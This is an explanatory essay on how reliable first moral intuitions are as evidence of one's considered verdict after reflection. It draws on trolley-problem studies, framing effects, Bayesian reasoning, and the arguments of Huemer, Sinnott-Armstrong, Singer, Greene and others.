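# How reliable first moral impressions are as evidence of what one would judge after reflection

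## What a first moral impression could be evidence of

People who hear about an imagined moral case usually have a sense of what is right before they reason about it. Philosophers call this first impression a moral intuition. *The epistemic value of intuitive moral judgements* (Musschenga, 2010) quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who defines it as a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of approval or disapproval, and without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn an inference. Philosophers use such impressions to test moral theories. Other people use them more casually, often as evidence of what they would still think if they knew more and had thought longer. Whether they are entitled to do so is a question for moral epistemology, the study of what justifies moral beliefs, and partly for experimental psychology.

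The best-known examples involve a runaway trolley, or tram. Philippa Foot introduced the problem in 1967, and *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson 1985) worked out the two versions most later writers discuss. In the switch case, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the bystander stands on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man and can save the five only by pushing him into the trolley's path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, yet they feel different. Thomson felt that the bystander may throw the switch, but everyone she asked about the footbridge case told her that pushing the man would be wrong.

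Larger samples show the same contrast in a weaker form. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% said that the man should throw the switch and 51% that he should push, and in every country more people favored the switch than the push. The 51% is far from Thomson's unanimous no, which may be partly because she asked whether pushing is permissible and they asked what the man should do. The visitors were also volunteers, and 36% of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves were young, college-educated men. People may also give a survey a different answer from the first one that struck them. The usual remedy is to ask participants for their immediate reaction, but *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a literature review on the Effective Altruism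 Forum, doubts that this works well.

### Truth, present view, considered verdict

Suppose a woman hears the switch case for the first time and it strikes her that the bystander may throw the switch. Her impression might be evidence of the moral truth, that is, of whether he really may. It might instead be evidence of her own settled view, the answer she would give on most days with the knowledge and beliefs she has now. Or it might be evidence of her considered verdict: the judgement she would reach about the same case after more knowledge, more thought and exposure to the main arguments. (Considered verdicts matter to Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea of extrapolated volition, on which a machine should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster.)

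These are easy to confuse because "that seems right to me" can express any of them, but they can differ, as Thomson's career shows. In 1985 she assumed that the bystander may turn the trolley, and spent her article looking for the reason. In 2008 she gave up that verdict. *Thomson's Trolley Switch* (Shaver 2011) reconstructs her argument, which starts by giving the bystander an extra option: he can turn the trolley onto himself. Morality does not demand that sacrifice, but if he declines to sacrifice himself, he cannot decently make the workman on the side track die instead. Most people would decline, so even when the extra option is removed, they cannot decently regard themselves as entitled to turn the trolley onto the workman. For the rare bystander who would have been willing to die, Thomson has a different reason against turning it: the workman has not consented, and the bystander has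 a permissible alternative, which is to do nothing.

Shaver thinks Thomson was right the first time. Perhaps someone who would not accept even a blackened toenail to save five lives cannot decently regard himself as entitled to blacken someone else's for the same purpose. He still ought to blacken it, because five lives matter more than a toenail, and a defect in his character does not change that. *Thomson's Trolley Problem* (2017) also argues that Thomson's revised position is mistaken.

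If these critics are right, Thomson's early impression was true, and it was a poor forecast of what she would think after another 23 years. If the Thomson of 2008 is right, the impression was false as well, although it expressed her settled view of 1985 perfectly. (Even a view that a philosopher reaches after decades of work is only a stand-in for her considered verdict. With another decade she might have changed back.)

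A first impression can also misrepresent a person's settled view and still correctly predict her considered verdict. A convinced utilitarian, who holds that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, might feel that pushing the man is wrong. She overrules the feeling for years because her theory implies that she should push, but eventually she gives up the theory and concludes that pushing him is wrong.

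The most troublesome case is a bias that survives reflection. Haidt holds that conscious moral reasoning usually comes after the verdict and defends it. Musschenga notes that both psychologists and philosophers have criticised him for this, but suppose he is right about some person on some subject. She thinks for a year, collects arguments for what she felt at the start, and keeps her original view. Her first impression accurately predicted her judgment after reflection, and would have done so even if it had come from a prejudice.

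A first impression can be a good predictor of a person's considered verdict and still be a poor guide to the truth. Suppose, for illustration, that a person's impressions match her considered verdicts on 90% of yes-or-no questions, and that 60% of those verdicts are true. An impression is true when it matches a true verdict or differs from a false one. If whether the impression matches the verdict is independent of whether the verdict is true, the probability that the impression is true is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58, only slightly better than a coin flip. Philosophers who define moral truth as whatever people would accept after ideal reflection will reject the example, since on their view the considered verdict cannot be false. They still have to distinguish that verdict from what a person thinks today.

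### Senses of "reliable"

In epistemology, a reliable belief is one that is likely to be correct. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, calls a belief unreliable when its chance of being wrong is high enough to defeat its justification. Reliability doesn't require perfect accuracy, since even eyesight would be unreliable by that standard.

Moral beliefs often cannot be checked against a known right answer. Musschenga contrasts this with an experiment by the psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis, in which participants chose among four apartments. The experimenters knew the right answer because they had given one apartment mostly good features. A few moral decisions can be checked in a similar way. If a team of doctors agrees that a donor heart should go to the neediest patient, someone could test whether quick or slow judgement picks that patient more often.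 But people do not agree on the criteria for decisions such as whether to genetically modify animals to produce medicines, and without agreed criteria nobody can show that the intuitive answer was better or worse than the reasoned one.

Researchers therefore measure other things that they also call reliability. The simplest is whether a person gives the same answer when asked again. Psychologists usually summarise this with a test-retest correlation, the correlation between the answers that the same people give to the same questions on two occasions. A value of 0 means that the first answers have no straight-line relationship to the second. Many specialists in testing consider values above 0.70 adequate, although Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, point out that this threshold is only a convention. More importantly, they add that some changes are not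 defects. If a participant revised her answer because she heard a good argument between the two occasions, the change is welcome, and only a change without a reason counts against her.

Another sense of "reliable" is independence from irrelevant features. An impression is reliable in this sense if it stays the same when the only changes are ones the person would, on reflection, call morally irrelevant. Psychologists call it a framing effect when rewording the same facts changes the verdict, and an order effect when changing the order of the cases does. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* reports that philosophers are no less subject to order effects than other people. What counts as irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, and sometimes a debatable one. Some experimenters replace "Jim" with "you" as the person who must act, and treat any difference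 in the answers as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's, and those facts could well matter.

Finally, an impression can be reliable in the sense that it agrees with the person's considered verdict, which is the sense that matters when people use a first reaction to predict later judgement. This kind of reliability is the hardest to measure, because nobody has observed a verdict reached under idealised conditions (full information, unlimited time, better self-knowledge). Experimenters can only measure what people think after some extra minutes or arguments.

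These measures constrain one another. Demaree-Cotton observes that inconsistency reveals error even when nobody knows the truth: if a person judges that throwing the switch is wrong under one wording and not wrong under another, one of the two judgements is false. If a share *d* of people give opposite answers to two versions of a case that do not differ in any relevant way, each of them is right about exactly one version. Everyone else is right about at most two, so average accuracy cannot exceed 1 − *d*/2. If 40% of people switch, average accuracy is at most 80%. The same limit applies to agreement with considered verdicts, as long as each person has a single considered verdict on the case. Consistency does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because someone who gives the same answer every time may be wrong every time.

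### How far one impression should move a person

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a considered verdict would agree with a first impression. The calculation requires a starting probability and the rates at which the impression occurs when the considered verdict would agree with it and when it would not. The numbers that follow are illustrative; nobody has measured them.

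Before she consults her feelings, let the woman with the switch case think it as likely as not that she would end up judging that the bystander may act. Call that considered verdict *V* and the corresponding impression *I*. Suppose that the impression occurs 90% of the time when her considered verdict agrees, and 30% of the time when it does not. Then

$$\frac{P(V\mid I)}{P(\neg V\mid I)}=\frac{P(V)}{P(\neg V)}\times\frac{P(I\mid V)}{P(I\mid \neg V)}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\times\frac{0.9}{0.3}=3.$$

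Odds of 3 to 1 are a probability of 75%. She has learned something from her impression, but she should still expect to change her mind in one such case out of four. If the 90% and 30% were instead 60% and 50%, the odds would be 1.2 to 1, or about 55%, and she would have learned almost nothing, however vivid the feeling was.

The strength of an impression as evidence depends only on the ratio of the two figures. An impression that occurs 90% of the time whichever way the considered verdict would go is worthless as evidence, even though it is correct in 90% of the cases where the verdict agrees with it. How likely *V* was beforehand also matters. If she had good grounds for putting the chance of *V* at only one in five, the stronger impression would raise it to about 43%, and her considered verdict would still probably go against her first reaction.

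Much of the disagreement about first impressions is over which pair of figures is more accurate, and for which cases. A person has some record for lies and broken promises, since she can remember how often her first reaction lasted. She has none for a case unlike anything she has met, so she must either use the ratio from familiar cases or admit that she doesn't know it.

### Two kinds of experiment

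Experimenters can look for changes of verdict in two ways. In a between-subjects experiment, they split the participants into groups at random, show each group one version of a case, and compare the share of each group that gives a particular verdict. In a within-subjects experiment, they show both versions to the same people.

Demaree-Cotton describes a hypothetical between-subjects study, in which each participant sees only one of two wordings. Under one wording 90% call an act right, and under the other 20% do. She infers that 70 people in every 100 would have answered differently under the other wording. This natural reading assumes that nobody switches against the trend. The figures also fit 90 people switching, 80 with the trend and 10 against it. If both groups had split evenly, anywhere from none to all of the participants could be switching. Demaree-Cotton notes that the group shares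 also leave open whether everyone is sometimes swayed or some people always are. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that between-subjects designs alone cannot accurately estimate the size of framing effects, so they ran a within-subjects study.

People who are asked the same question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it. In their study of stability, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong left six to eight days between the two sessions and changed the characters' names so that fewer participants would recognise the stories. Awad and colleagues, by contrast, had each visitor judge the switch, the footbridge and a third trolley case in a single session, in random order, so for some visitors, judging the footbridge case first may have affected their answer about the switch.

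Showing two cases side by side can even reverse how people rank them. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 participants, some of which compared killing one person directly to save many with killing one person indirectly to save a few. Participants thought the direct killing was worse when they rated the acts separately, but thought the indirect killing was worse when they rated them together. This reversal appeared within the same people as well as between groups. One could argue that the joint rating is more reflective, since it makes the difference in lives saved easy to see. The separate rating is closer to a person's first impression of a single case.

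## The case for trusting first impressions by default

The woman who has just heard the switch case does not know how often her first reactions to such cases last. Some philosophers think she may still rely on her impression until she finds a reason not to. Michael Huemer defends a general version of this view, which he calls phenomenal conservatism, in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007). He argues that if something seems true to a person, that impression gives her at least some justification for believing it, unless she has a defeater (a reason for doubt). He applies the principle equally to sight, memory, introspection and moral intuition.

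Huemer distinguishes seemings from beliefs. His example is the naive comprehension axiom of set theory, roughly the claim that for any condition there is a set of exactly the things that meet it. The axiom leads to contradictions, so mathematicians reject it, but it still seems correct to people who know this.

Some philosophers who trust intuitions exclude hasty ones. Laurence BonJour holds that an intuition justifies a belief only after reasonably careful consideration. Huemer replies that even a cursory glance gives some justification, but he concedes that careless beliefs are usually badly justified in practice, because people have a defeater in their good grounds for thinking that carelessness causes mistakes. If people discovered that thinking too long made their intuitive judgements worse, they should prefer the hasty ones. The default is therefore weaker than it sounds, because whether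 a quick reaction deserves trust depends on the factual question of how quick reactions compare with slower ones.

### Why Huemer thinks the alternative defeats itself

Huemer's main argument starts from the psychological claim that people believe things because they seem true, with a few exceptions such as faith and self-deception. He adds that a belief is justified only if it rests on a source of justification. In his example, Henry understands compelling arguments for evolution but stubbornly rejects it until a tarot reader tells him to accept it. Henry had justification for the belief all along, but his belief is unjustified because it rests on the tarot reading. If seemings are never a source of justification, then almost every belief is unjustified for the same reason, including the belief that phenomenal conservatism is false. Huemer concludes that nobody could be justified in rejecting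 phenomenal conservatism, though he does not claim to have proved it.

*Defeating the self-defeat argument for phenomenal conservativism* challenges the premise that all justified beliefs rest on seemings. Mizrahi argues that defenders of rival theories can construct self-defeat arguments of the same form, so the argument does not favor Huemer's theory over theirs. Huemer has replied that these parallel arguments are unsound, but Mizrahi disagrees.

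A critic of moral intuition can also avoid the argument by accepting seemings in general and excluding only the moral ones. Her position is not self-defeating as long as her reasons for the exclusion are not moral impressions. Huemer requires anyone who restricts the principle to name a relevant difference between the good seemings and the bad ones, and to show that this difference influences what people believe. The critic might say that moral impressions are unusually prone to error. Huemer could classify her evidence for this as a defeater, and then they would disagree mostly about how often defeaters occur.

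Huemer's principle also guarantees very little, since "some justification" could be a tiny amount. If justification is a matter of probability, an impression that shifts the odds from 1:1 to 1.2:1 satisfies the principle, even though such an impression is nearly useless.

### From present impressions to later verdicts

Phenomenal conservatism concerns what people are justified in believing, but Huemer's account of how they form beliefs also has a consequence for what they would conclude after reflection. A person who reflects has to reason from what seems true to her, and she gives up an impression because others outweigh it. Logicians, for example, gave up the comprehension axiom because they derived contradictions from it and kept the intuition that nothing that entails a contradiction is true. Huemer thinks that examining the axiom more closely would not have exposed the mistake. If considered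 verdicts come from impressions, and a person already has many of those impressions, then her present impressions should predict her considered verdicts better than chance.

A first impression is a better guide to the considered verdict when fewer other impressions bear on the case. Suppose that the considered verdict goes with the majority of the relevant impressions, that all of them count equally, and that each of the others is independently as likely to oppose the first impression as to support it. The first impression then matches the considered verdict 75% of the time with two others, 64% with eight, and 54% with a hundred. Real impressions are not independent. Someone who feels that pushing the man is wrong probably also feels that it is wrong to use people as tools, so her first verdict is more likely to match her considered one than it would be if her impressions were independent.

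### Self-evidence and adequate understanding

Other defenders of intuition require more than a seeming. Musschenga attributes to Robert Audi and Russ Shafer-Landau the view that intuitions are understandings of self-evident propositions, and that anyone who adequately understands such a proposition is justified in believing it without inferring it from anything else. Audi has since recognised intuitive seemings as well, which incline a person to believe something but are not yet beliefs. Musschenga agrees with Matthew Bedke that the self-evidence view is inadequate because it allows only true intuitions. A person with a false impression would then have no intuition, although she could not tell this by introspection.

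Adequate understanding may take a long time. Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, recalls that W. D. Ross, the leading intuitionist of the last century, first called it self-evident that pleasure is intrinsically good, but decided after further reflection that it is not.

Ross thought that the self-evident moral claims were those about what counts for or against an act, such as the claim that having made a promise is a reason to keep it. He did not think verdicts on particular cases were self-evident. Other reasons can outweigh a promise, so someone can be certain that the promise is a reason to act and still not know what to do. Much of the evidence on framing therefore does not count against his theory, because it concerns verdicts on whole cases.

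James Andow tested the more modest claims in 2018. He asked people, for instance, whether the fact that pushing a bystander will kill him counts against pushing him. Framing made little difference overall, but in some experiments about a third of the participants disagreed with claims that are supposed to be self-evident. Dabbagh suspected that they had read "counts against" as "should not be done", so he reran two of the experiments with both the original wording and a clearer version. The clearer version first asked what the agent should do, then explained that each claim was about one aspect of the act, considered on its own. He also replaced the six-point scale with a choice between "agree" and "disagree".

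| | Experiment 1 (427 people) | Experiment 2 (399 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement, original wording | 70% | 66% |
| Agreement, clearer wording | 90% | 87% |
| Inconsistent across switch and footbridge, original wording | 23% | 26% |
| Inconsistent across switch and footbridge, clearer wording | 10% | 12% |
| Correct answers to a simple puzzle about three people's heights | 89% | 90% |

The clearer wording also eliminated an order effect. With the original wording, 91% of people who saw the switch case first agreed that saving five people counts in favor of diverting the trolley, compared with 62% of those who saw it after the footbridge case. With the clearer wording, the figures were 95% and 93%.

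So a good part of the disagreement was probably misunderstanding. But Dabbagh changed several things at once and cannot say which mattered. He also concedes that his clearer statements combined two claims, that the death is a negative aspect of pushing and that it counts against pushing, and that people may have been agreeing mainly with the first. He thinks his results remove a reason for calling these intuitions unreliable but do not show that they are reliable. The results also provide little evidence about verdicts. The woman with the switch case can be sure that one death counts against diverting the trolley and that five lives count in favor, and still have no idea what she would conclude after a year of thought.

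### Intuition as a learned model of people

In a 2016 lecture, Peter Railton offered an explanation of why verdicts on whole cases might be informative (reported in Blumenthal-Barby's *In Defense of Intuition*). On his account, people facing a choice unconsciously build mental models that predict and evaluate the options, and they notice only a sense that one option is good or bad. The models draw on long social experience, so this sense can reflect knowledge that the person could not put into words.

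Railton's evidence comes from four trolley-style cases. Roughly 70% of people say that one should flip the switch, and roughly 30% say that one should push the man off the footbridge. In a third case, terrorists with bombs are about to rush onto a bus, and a passenger getting off can set off the bombs by pushing the man in front of him into the terrorists. About 70% say he should push. In the last case, someone can beckon a man onto the track, where the trolley will hit him instead of five other people, and about 30% approve. Most people therefore approve of pushing on the bus but not on the footbridge, and beckoning, which involves no contact, is as unpopular as the footbridge push.

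Railton then asked people to imagine that the agent was a friend and to say whether they would trust him more, less or the same afterwards. Trust stayed about the same in the switch case, rose in the bus case, and fell in the footbridge and beckoning cases. He infers that people imagine what kind of person would do such a thing and base their verdict on that. If he is right, answers that look erratic follow a consistent pattern.

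The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on only four cases, and the influence could run the other way, with people trusting the friend less because they have already judged that he acted wrongly. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by keeping the act fixed and varying what participants know about the agent's character. Even if Railton's explanation is correct, what an act reveals about a person is a separate question from whether he should do it, as Shaver's toenail example showed. Blumenthal-Barby likewise says that the findings leave open how people ought to judge. If the woman would decide after reflection that the agent's trustworthiness is irrelevant, her first impression could reflect a good understanding of people and still be a poor predictor of her verdict.

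A model learned from ordinary life should work best on cases that resemble ordinary life, and Joshua Greene argues that intuition is a poor guide to unfamiliar problems. Jim Woodward and John Allman infer from research on social intuition that moral intuitions can sometimes beat deliberate reasoning. Musschenga raises a related doubt about this inference, since skill at reading faces and moods doesn't help anyone judge whether sex between a brother and sister is wrong. Woodward and Allman also rely partly on Dijksterhuis's work, but his apartment experiment is a problem for the defense of *first* impressions. Participants whom the experimenters distracted for a while before they chose preferred the good apartment to the bad one, while those who chose immediately or thought about it consciously showed no preference. Taken at face value, this result supports setting a question aside for a while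 before answering it.

### Disagreement and the coin toss

Killoren (2010), in *Moral intuitions, reliability and disagreement*, defends intuition by a much lower standard. Jeb and Matt both want to do the right thing. Jeb considers the facts and does what seems right to him, while Matt tosses a coin. Killoren asks whether there is any good reason to think that Jeb's method is no better than Matt's. He assumes that moral truth does not depend on anyone's intuitions, and that intuitions are people's only source of information about it.

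In his view, showing that emotions produce moral intuitions would not be enough to discredit them. A feeling can indicate that an act is wrong without making it wrong, just as a thermometer indicates a room's temperature without heating it. He takes disagreement more seriously. Suppose that most people in history felt that slavery was permissible and were as good at moral intuition as people today. If everyone's intuitions deserve equal weight, someone who now feels that slavery is wrong should apparently conclude that it is probably permissible.

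Killoren answers with a story about watches. A watchmaker's own watch reads 11:56. An experimenter guesses that the time is 11:50, searches through tens of thousands of watches by equally good makers until he finds one that agrees, and shows it to the watchmaker. The watchmaker can reasonably go on trusting his own watch, because the experimenter could probably have found a watch to match a wrong guess too. Killoren calls such an encounter "rigged" and suggests that cultural or biological selection may rig our encounters with other people's intuitions. If only supporters of slavery could survive in some society, a visitor who finds that everyone there supports it has learned almost nothing about whether slavery is right.

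Killoren thinks that a similar history does not discredit the visitor's own intuition. This is harder to accept, because if she had grown up in the other society, she would have had the opposite impression and trusted it just as much. Killoren admits that, by his reasoning, a supporter of slavery from that society could be justified in keeping his view even after he and the visitor had agreed on all the relevant facts. He also admits that he has offered no positive reason to think that intuition is more reliable than a coin toss. His argument might also fail if the process that produced today's opposition to slavery usually produces support for it.

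Disagreement between people casts less doubt on first impressions as predictions of what each person would judge after reflection than as evidence of what is right. Two people may still disagree after reflecting, so a supporter of slavery may be wrong about slavery even if his first impression accurately predicts his considered view.

### The impressions that Huemer would discount

Although Huemer trusts seemings by default, he does not think common-sense morality will survive scrutiny. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) accepts that culture, evolution, self-interest and emotion distort many moral intuitions, and that intuitions conflict. Most people feel that it is seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond, that it is not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief, and that it makes no moral difference how conspicuous a victim's suffering is. If conspicuousness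 explains why the two cases feel different, we have to give up at least one of these intuitions.

Sharon Street has argued that reflection cannot correct distorted judgements if people have only those judgements to reflect with. Huemer replies with the example of a detective who separately interviews six witnesses to a robbery. Two report the same license plate, and the other four each report a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the plate that two of them reported is probably correct, because independent mistakes would hardly ever match. Likewise, he says, even if only a third of our moral intuitions were accurate, we might still be able to identify them because they fit together.

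The analogy holds only if the witnesses have not conferred. People who share an upbringing and an evolutionary history are like witnesses who have conferred, so even their errors may agree. Huemer's remedy is to screen intuitions for bias. He would distrust those that are peculiar to one culture or flatter it, those that favor the person who has them, and those that recommend behavior that helps people reproduce, especially if they fit poorly with other intuitions. For example, evidence that evolution produced the feeling that incest is wrong is a reason not to rely on that feeling, though it is not evidence that incest is permissible.

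He then compares intuitions by how general they are:

- Intuitions about particular cases are especially exposed to bias, since cases arouse stronger emotions than abstract principles do, and culture and evolution mostly shape attitudes to specific behavior.
- Intuitions about middling rules, such as that adultery is wrong, have the same weakness, and people also tend to judge them by typical examples and overlook the odd ones.
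- Very abstract principles are less exposed to bias, but overgeneralisation is a serious danger.
- Formal principles, which evaluate nothing by themselves, are the ones Huemer considers unusually trustworthy. One example is the transitivity of "better than": if one outcome beats a second and the second beats a third, the first also beats the third.

Even some formal principles may be overgeneralisations. Huemer includes the principle that if it is wrong to do A and wrong to do B, it is wrong to do both. A doctor might have two drugs, either of which would harm a patient alone, while both together would cure him. (Huemer could answer that giving one drug is not wrong if she is going to give the other.)

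A first impression of a trolley case is an intuition about a particular case, so Huemer's default gives it some weight, but his ranking then removes much of that weight. His advice also affects how well the impression predicts a person's considered verdict. Someone who follows it will overturn more of her verdicts on cases than someone who adjusts her principles to protect them, so the same first impression will predict her considered verdict less well.

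## The case for discounting first impressions

Huemer discounts only some intuitions about cases. Several other philosophers hold that a first impression of a case like the footbridge deserves little or no weight until something else supports it. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong bases this view on how intuitions vary, Peter Singer and Joshua Greene base it on how people came to have them, and Edouard Machery bases it on how strange the cases are. All four write mainly about whether intuitions are true, so a person could accept everything they say about truth and still use her first impression to predict what she would think after reflection.

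### From many intuitions to each one

Sinnott-Armstrong's target is the view that people can be justified in believing some moral claims without inferring them from anything else. The version of his argument that he published in 2008, which Demaree-Cotton quotes, runs roughly like this:

1. Moral intuitions that arise where they are unreliable, when we ought to know this, need inferential confirmation (support from other beliefs) to be justified.
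2. Wherever framing effects sway moral intuitions, those intuitions are unreliable.
3. Framing effects sway moral intuitions in many situations.
4. We ought to be aware of that.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions need inferential confirmation to be justified.

This conclusion covers only the circumstances in which framing effects occur. Sinnott-Armstrong wants a conclusion about every moral intuition, including those that nobody has tested. An example with thermometers illustrates the step from "many" to "each". A woman has a box of a hundred thermometers and knows that many are faulty, but not how many or which. She picks one, and it reads 21 degrees. It may be accurate, but she has no reason to think it better than the rest, so she should estimate the chance that it is faulty from her best guess about the share of faulty thermometers in the box. If she guesses that 40 are faulty,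 she should put the chance at 40%. She should check the reading before she relies on it, and she should do the same with every other thermometer in the box, including the accurate ones.

Sinnott-Armstrong (2011) uses an example about wine, which *Sinnott-Armstrong's Empirical Challenge to Moral Intuitionism* (Hermann 2017) examines in detail. If 60% of the wine sold in California was made there, someone who knows nothing else about her glass should put the probability that it is Californian at 0.6. If she learns that it came from a shop where 99% of the wine is Italian, she should use the shop's figure instead. She then tastes the wine and it strikes her as Californian, though she can't say why. Sinnott-Armstrong thinks this should raise her estimate only if she is an experienced taster. The taste impression stands for a moral intuition, so on his view an intuition without a record of success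 provides no evidence. In Bayesian terms, the novice should treat her impression as equally likely whether the wine is Californian or not.

The principle behind both examples is hard to fault, but the argument also needs a high error rate, and premise 3 does not supply one. "Many" is a number, while reliability is a rate. Ten thousand faulty thermometers are a lot, but in a box of a million they would leave each thermometer 99% likely to work. Sinnott-Armstrong declines to name an exact cutoff, though he says that a belief is not justified if the believer should put its chance of error as high as 0.45. Demaree-Cotton objects that he never estimates how often framing decides a verdict, and doubts that the experiments support a large enough figure. Hermann makes a similar complaint: the studies identify things that interfere with true moral belief, which is not the same as finding that moral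 beliefs in general are often false. (Framing may matter even if it rarely reverses a verdict. Andow, in *Reliable but not home free?*, argues that its effect on the strength of intuitions still has to count, and people do treat a strong feeling as a sign that they will keep it.)

The error rate also depends on which class a belief is assigned to. "Killing an innocent person for fun is wrong" and a verdict on the footbridge case are both moral beliefs, but hardly anyone would class them together. Sinnott-Armstrong lets believers use a lower error rate if they have special evidence that their belief belongs to a more reliable class. Hermann thinks even this relies too much on statistics, because people do not normally attach probabilities of being correct to their moral beliefs, and not every moral belief is open to reasonable doubt. That seems right about killing for fun, but it is a weak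 defense of a first reaction to the footbridge case, which reasonable people do doubt.

According to Sinnott-Armstrong, even special evidence would not help the intuitionist, because a belief that depends on such evidence depends on inference. Ballantyne and Thurow (2013), in *Moral Intuitionism Defeated?*, dispute what his argument assumes about how doubts defeat justification. One could say, for instance, that a driver who hears that her speedometer is broken, and then hears that it isn't, can go back to simply reading it. But this dispute matters little to someone who wants to predict her own considered verdict, because she would gladly infer it from a track record.

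She needs to know whether Sinnott-Armstrong's sources of error would also make her first impression a bad forecast of her considered judgment. *Moral Intuitions, Moral Expertise and Moral Reasoning* (Musschenga 2009) lists five grounds he gave in 2006 for requiring confirmation of a belief: the believer is partial, people disagree and nothing independent favors one side, emotion clouds the believer's judgment, the circumstances are conducive to illusion, or the belief has an unreliable or disreputable source. Framing effects do make first impressions worse forecasts, since opposite answers to the same case cannot both match a single considered verdict. Disagreement between people is a poor reason to expect a bad forecast, as the earlier example of Killoren's supporter of slavery showed.

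Partiality and emotion make a first impression a worse forecast of one's reflective judgment if they would not survive reflection. Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt gave people a hypnotic suggestion to feel disgust on reading the word "take" or "often", and those people then judged the acts in stories containing the word more harshly. This disgust is bad evidence that an act is wrong, because it has nothing to do with the act, and it is probably also a bad forecast, because it would be gone on a later reading. A lifelong partiality towards one's own family is more likely to survive reflection, and if it did, it would not make the forecast less accurate.

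### Reactions with the wrong history

Singer's *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005) builds on a 2001 study in which Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they thought about moral dilemmas. The footbridge case engaged areas associated with emotion, and the switch case engaged areas associated with reasoning. Singer attributed the difference to evolution. For most of human history people lived in small groups and attacked each other by hitting, pushing and strangling, or with sticks and stones, so natural selection had time to produce a quick emotional response to such violence. Killing someone by diverting a trolley has been possible for only a century or two. Singer argued that it makes no moral difference whether a method of killing was available a million years ago, and concluded that there is little point in designing a moral theory to match responses with this origin.

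In *Fresh Air?*, Tersman (2007) identifies an error in this reasoning. Explaining a belief can mean explaining why someone holds it or why it is true. A person's schooling explains why she believes that the earth is round, but physics explains why it is round. Singer explained only why people feel a difference between the two trolley cases. Even if they feel it because one method of killing is older than the other, and age is morally irrelevant, the cases may still differ in some other way that matters a great deal.

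One could repair the argument by claiming that emotion distorts moral judgment, as drink distorts the judgment of someone who reports a UFO. Singer's defenders could add that hunches are especially unreliable outside the conditions that formed them, just as an experienced mountain guide deserves trust on her mountain but not in the Australian bush. Tersman has two doubts. We can check whether the guide's hunches were right, but we probably have no independent access to the moral truth. Emotion may also help moral judgment, because someone without empathy could fail to notice whose interests are at stake. Smith (2010), in *On Sinnott-Armstrong's Case Against Moral Intuitionism*, makes the same point with a comparison from James Lenman. Nobody would dismiss a piano competition judge's verdict because a scan found activity in the emotional areas of his brain.

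Tersman prefers to repair the argument with a weaker claim. After the murder of the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme, his widow picked a man out of a line-up, and a court convicted him mainly on her word. She had heard beforehand that the suspect was a homeless alcoholic, and all the other men in the line-up were police officers. The appeal court acquitted the suspect. What she had heard could explain her choice whether or not he was guilty, so her choice was weak evidence of his guilt, though this did not show that he was innocent. Tersman calls this a debunking explanation. If evolution explains why people recoil from pushing the man off the footbridge, whether or not pushing him is wrong, then their recoiling is no evidence that it is wrong.

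Tersman expects findings of this kind to settle less than enthusiasts hope, since philosophers usually find ways to fit new data into almost any theory. His example is reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and verdicts on cases until they fit together. Singer thought his own argument counted against this method. Tersman replies that the method starts from judgments people make with some confidence, good information and no obvious bias, so it already excludes gut reactions. If evolved emotions do turn out to distort judgment, its users can also exclude the judgments those emotions produced. This is a good defense of the method, but it doesn't support relying on first impressions, because the method excludes them.

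A debunking explanation can change a person's considered verdict only by changing their mind when they learn of it. Full information would presumably include the evolutionary explanation. After learning it, one person might no longer object to pushing the man, while another might accept the explanation in full and still judge the push wrong, which Tersman says is consistent. Singer's argument does not establish which response is typical.

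### Problems without trial and error

Greene's later argument, in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), does not depend on a particular story about Stone Age violence. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and convenient in the situations they suit, and the manual mode is slow but flexible. His argument has roughly these steps:

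1. People reach moral judgments by fast automatic responses and by slower, controlled reasoning.
2. Fast responses work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through genes, culture or personal experience.
3. Some moral problems are unfamiliar in the sense that none of these has supplied enough trial and error.
4. So on those problems people should rely less on their fast responses and more on reasoning.

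Greene says that to expect a fast response to get an unfamiliar problem right would be to expect a cognitive miracle.

The evidence for the first step comes from experiments that interfere with slow thinking. *A Dual Process Theory of Ethical Judgement*, a set of lecture notes, describes two. Greene and his colleagues found that a second mental task slowed participants' judgments in favor of saving more lives, but not their other judgments. Bastien Trémolière and Jean-François Bonnefon found that time pressure made judgments in favor of saving more lives less common, but only when the number saved was small compared with the number killed. When the number saved was largest, people under time pressure favored killing some to save more as often as everyone else did. So quick judgments can respond to numbers if the numbers are big enough. Neither experiment is evidence about which judgments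 are correct, so the case for distrusting first impressions depends on the second step.

That step is plausible for skills like catching a ball, where mistakes are obvious. In ethics it is less clear what trial and error would be correcting. Genes that lead to more descendants spread whether or not the behavior they encourage is right, and a culture can pass on a rule because it suits the rulers. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, whose work Musschenga discusses, distinguishes kind learning environments, which give accurate and timely feedback, from wicked ones, where feedback is missing or misleading and people grow confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. Children in a family of criminals, for example, get plenty of moral practice, but with misleading feedback. Long experience with a kind of problem therefore does not guarantee that moral intuitions about it are true. Greene's argument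 gives reasons to distrust intuitions about unfamiliar problems, but it does not give equally good reasons to trust intuitions about familiar ones.

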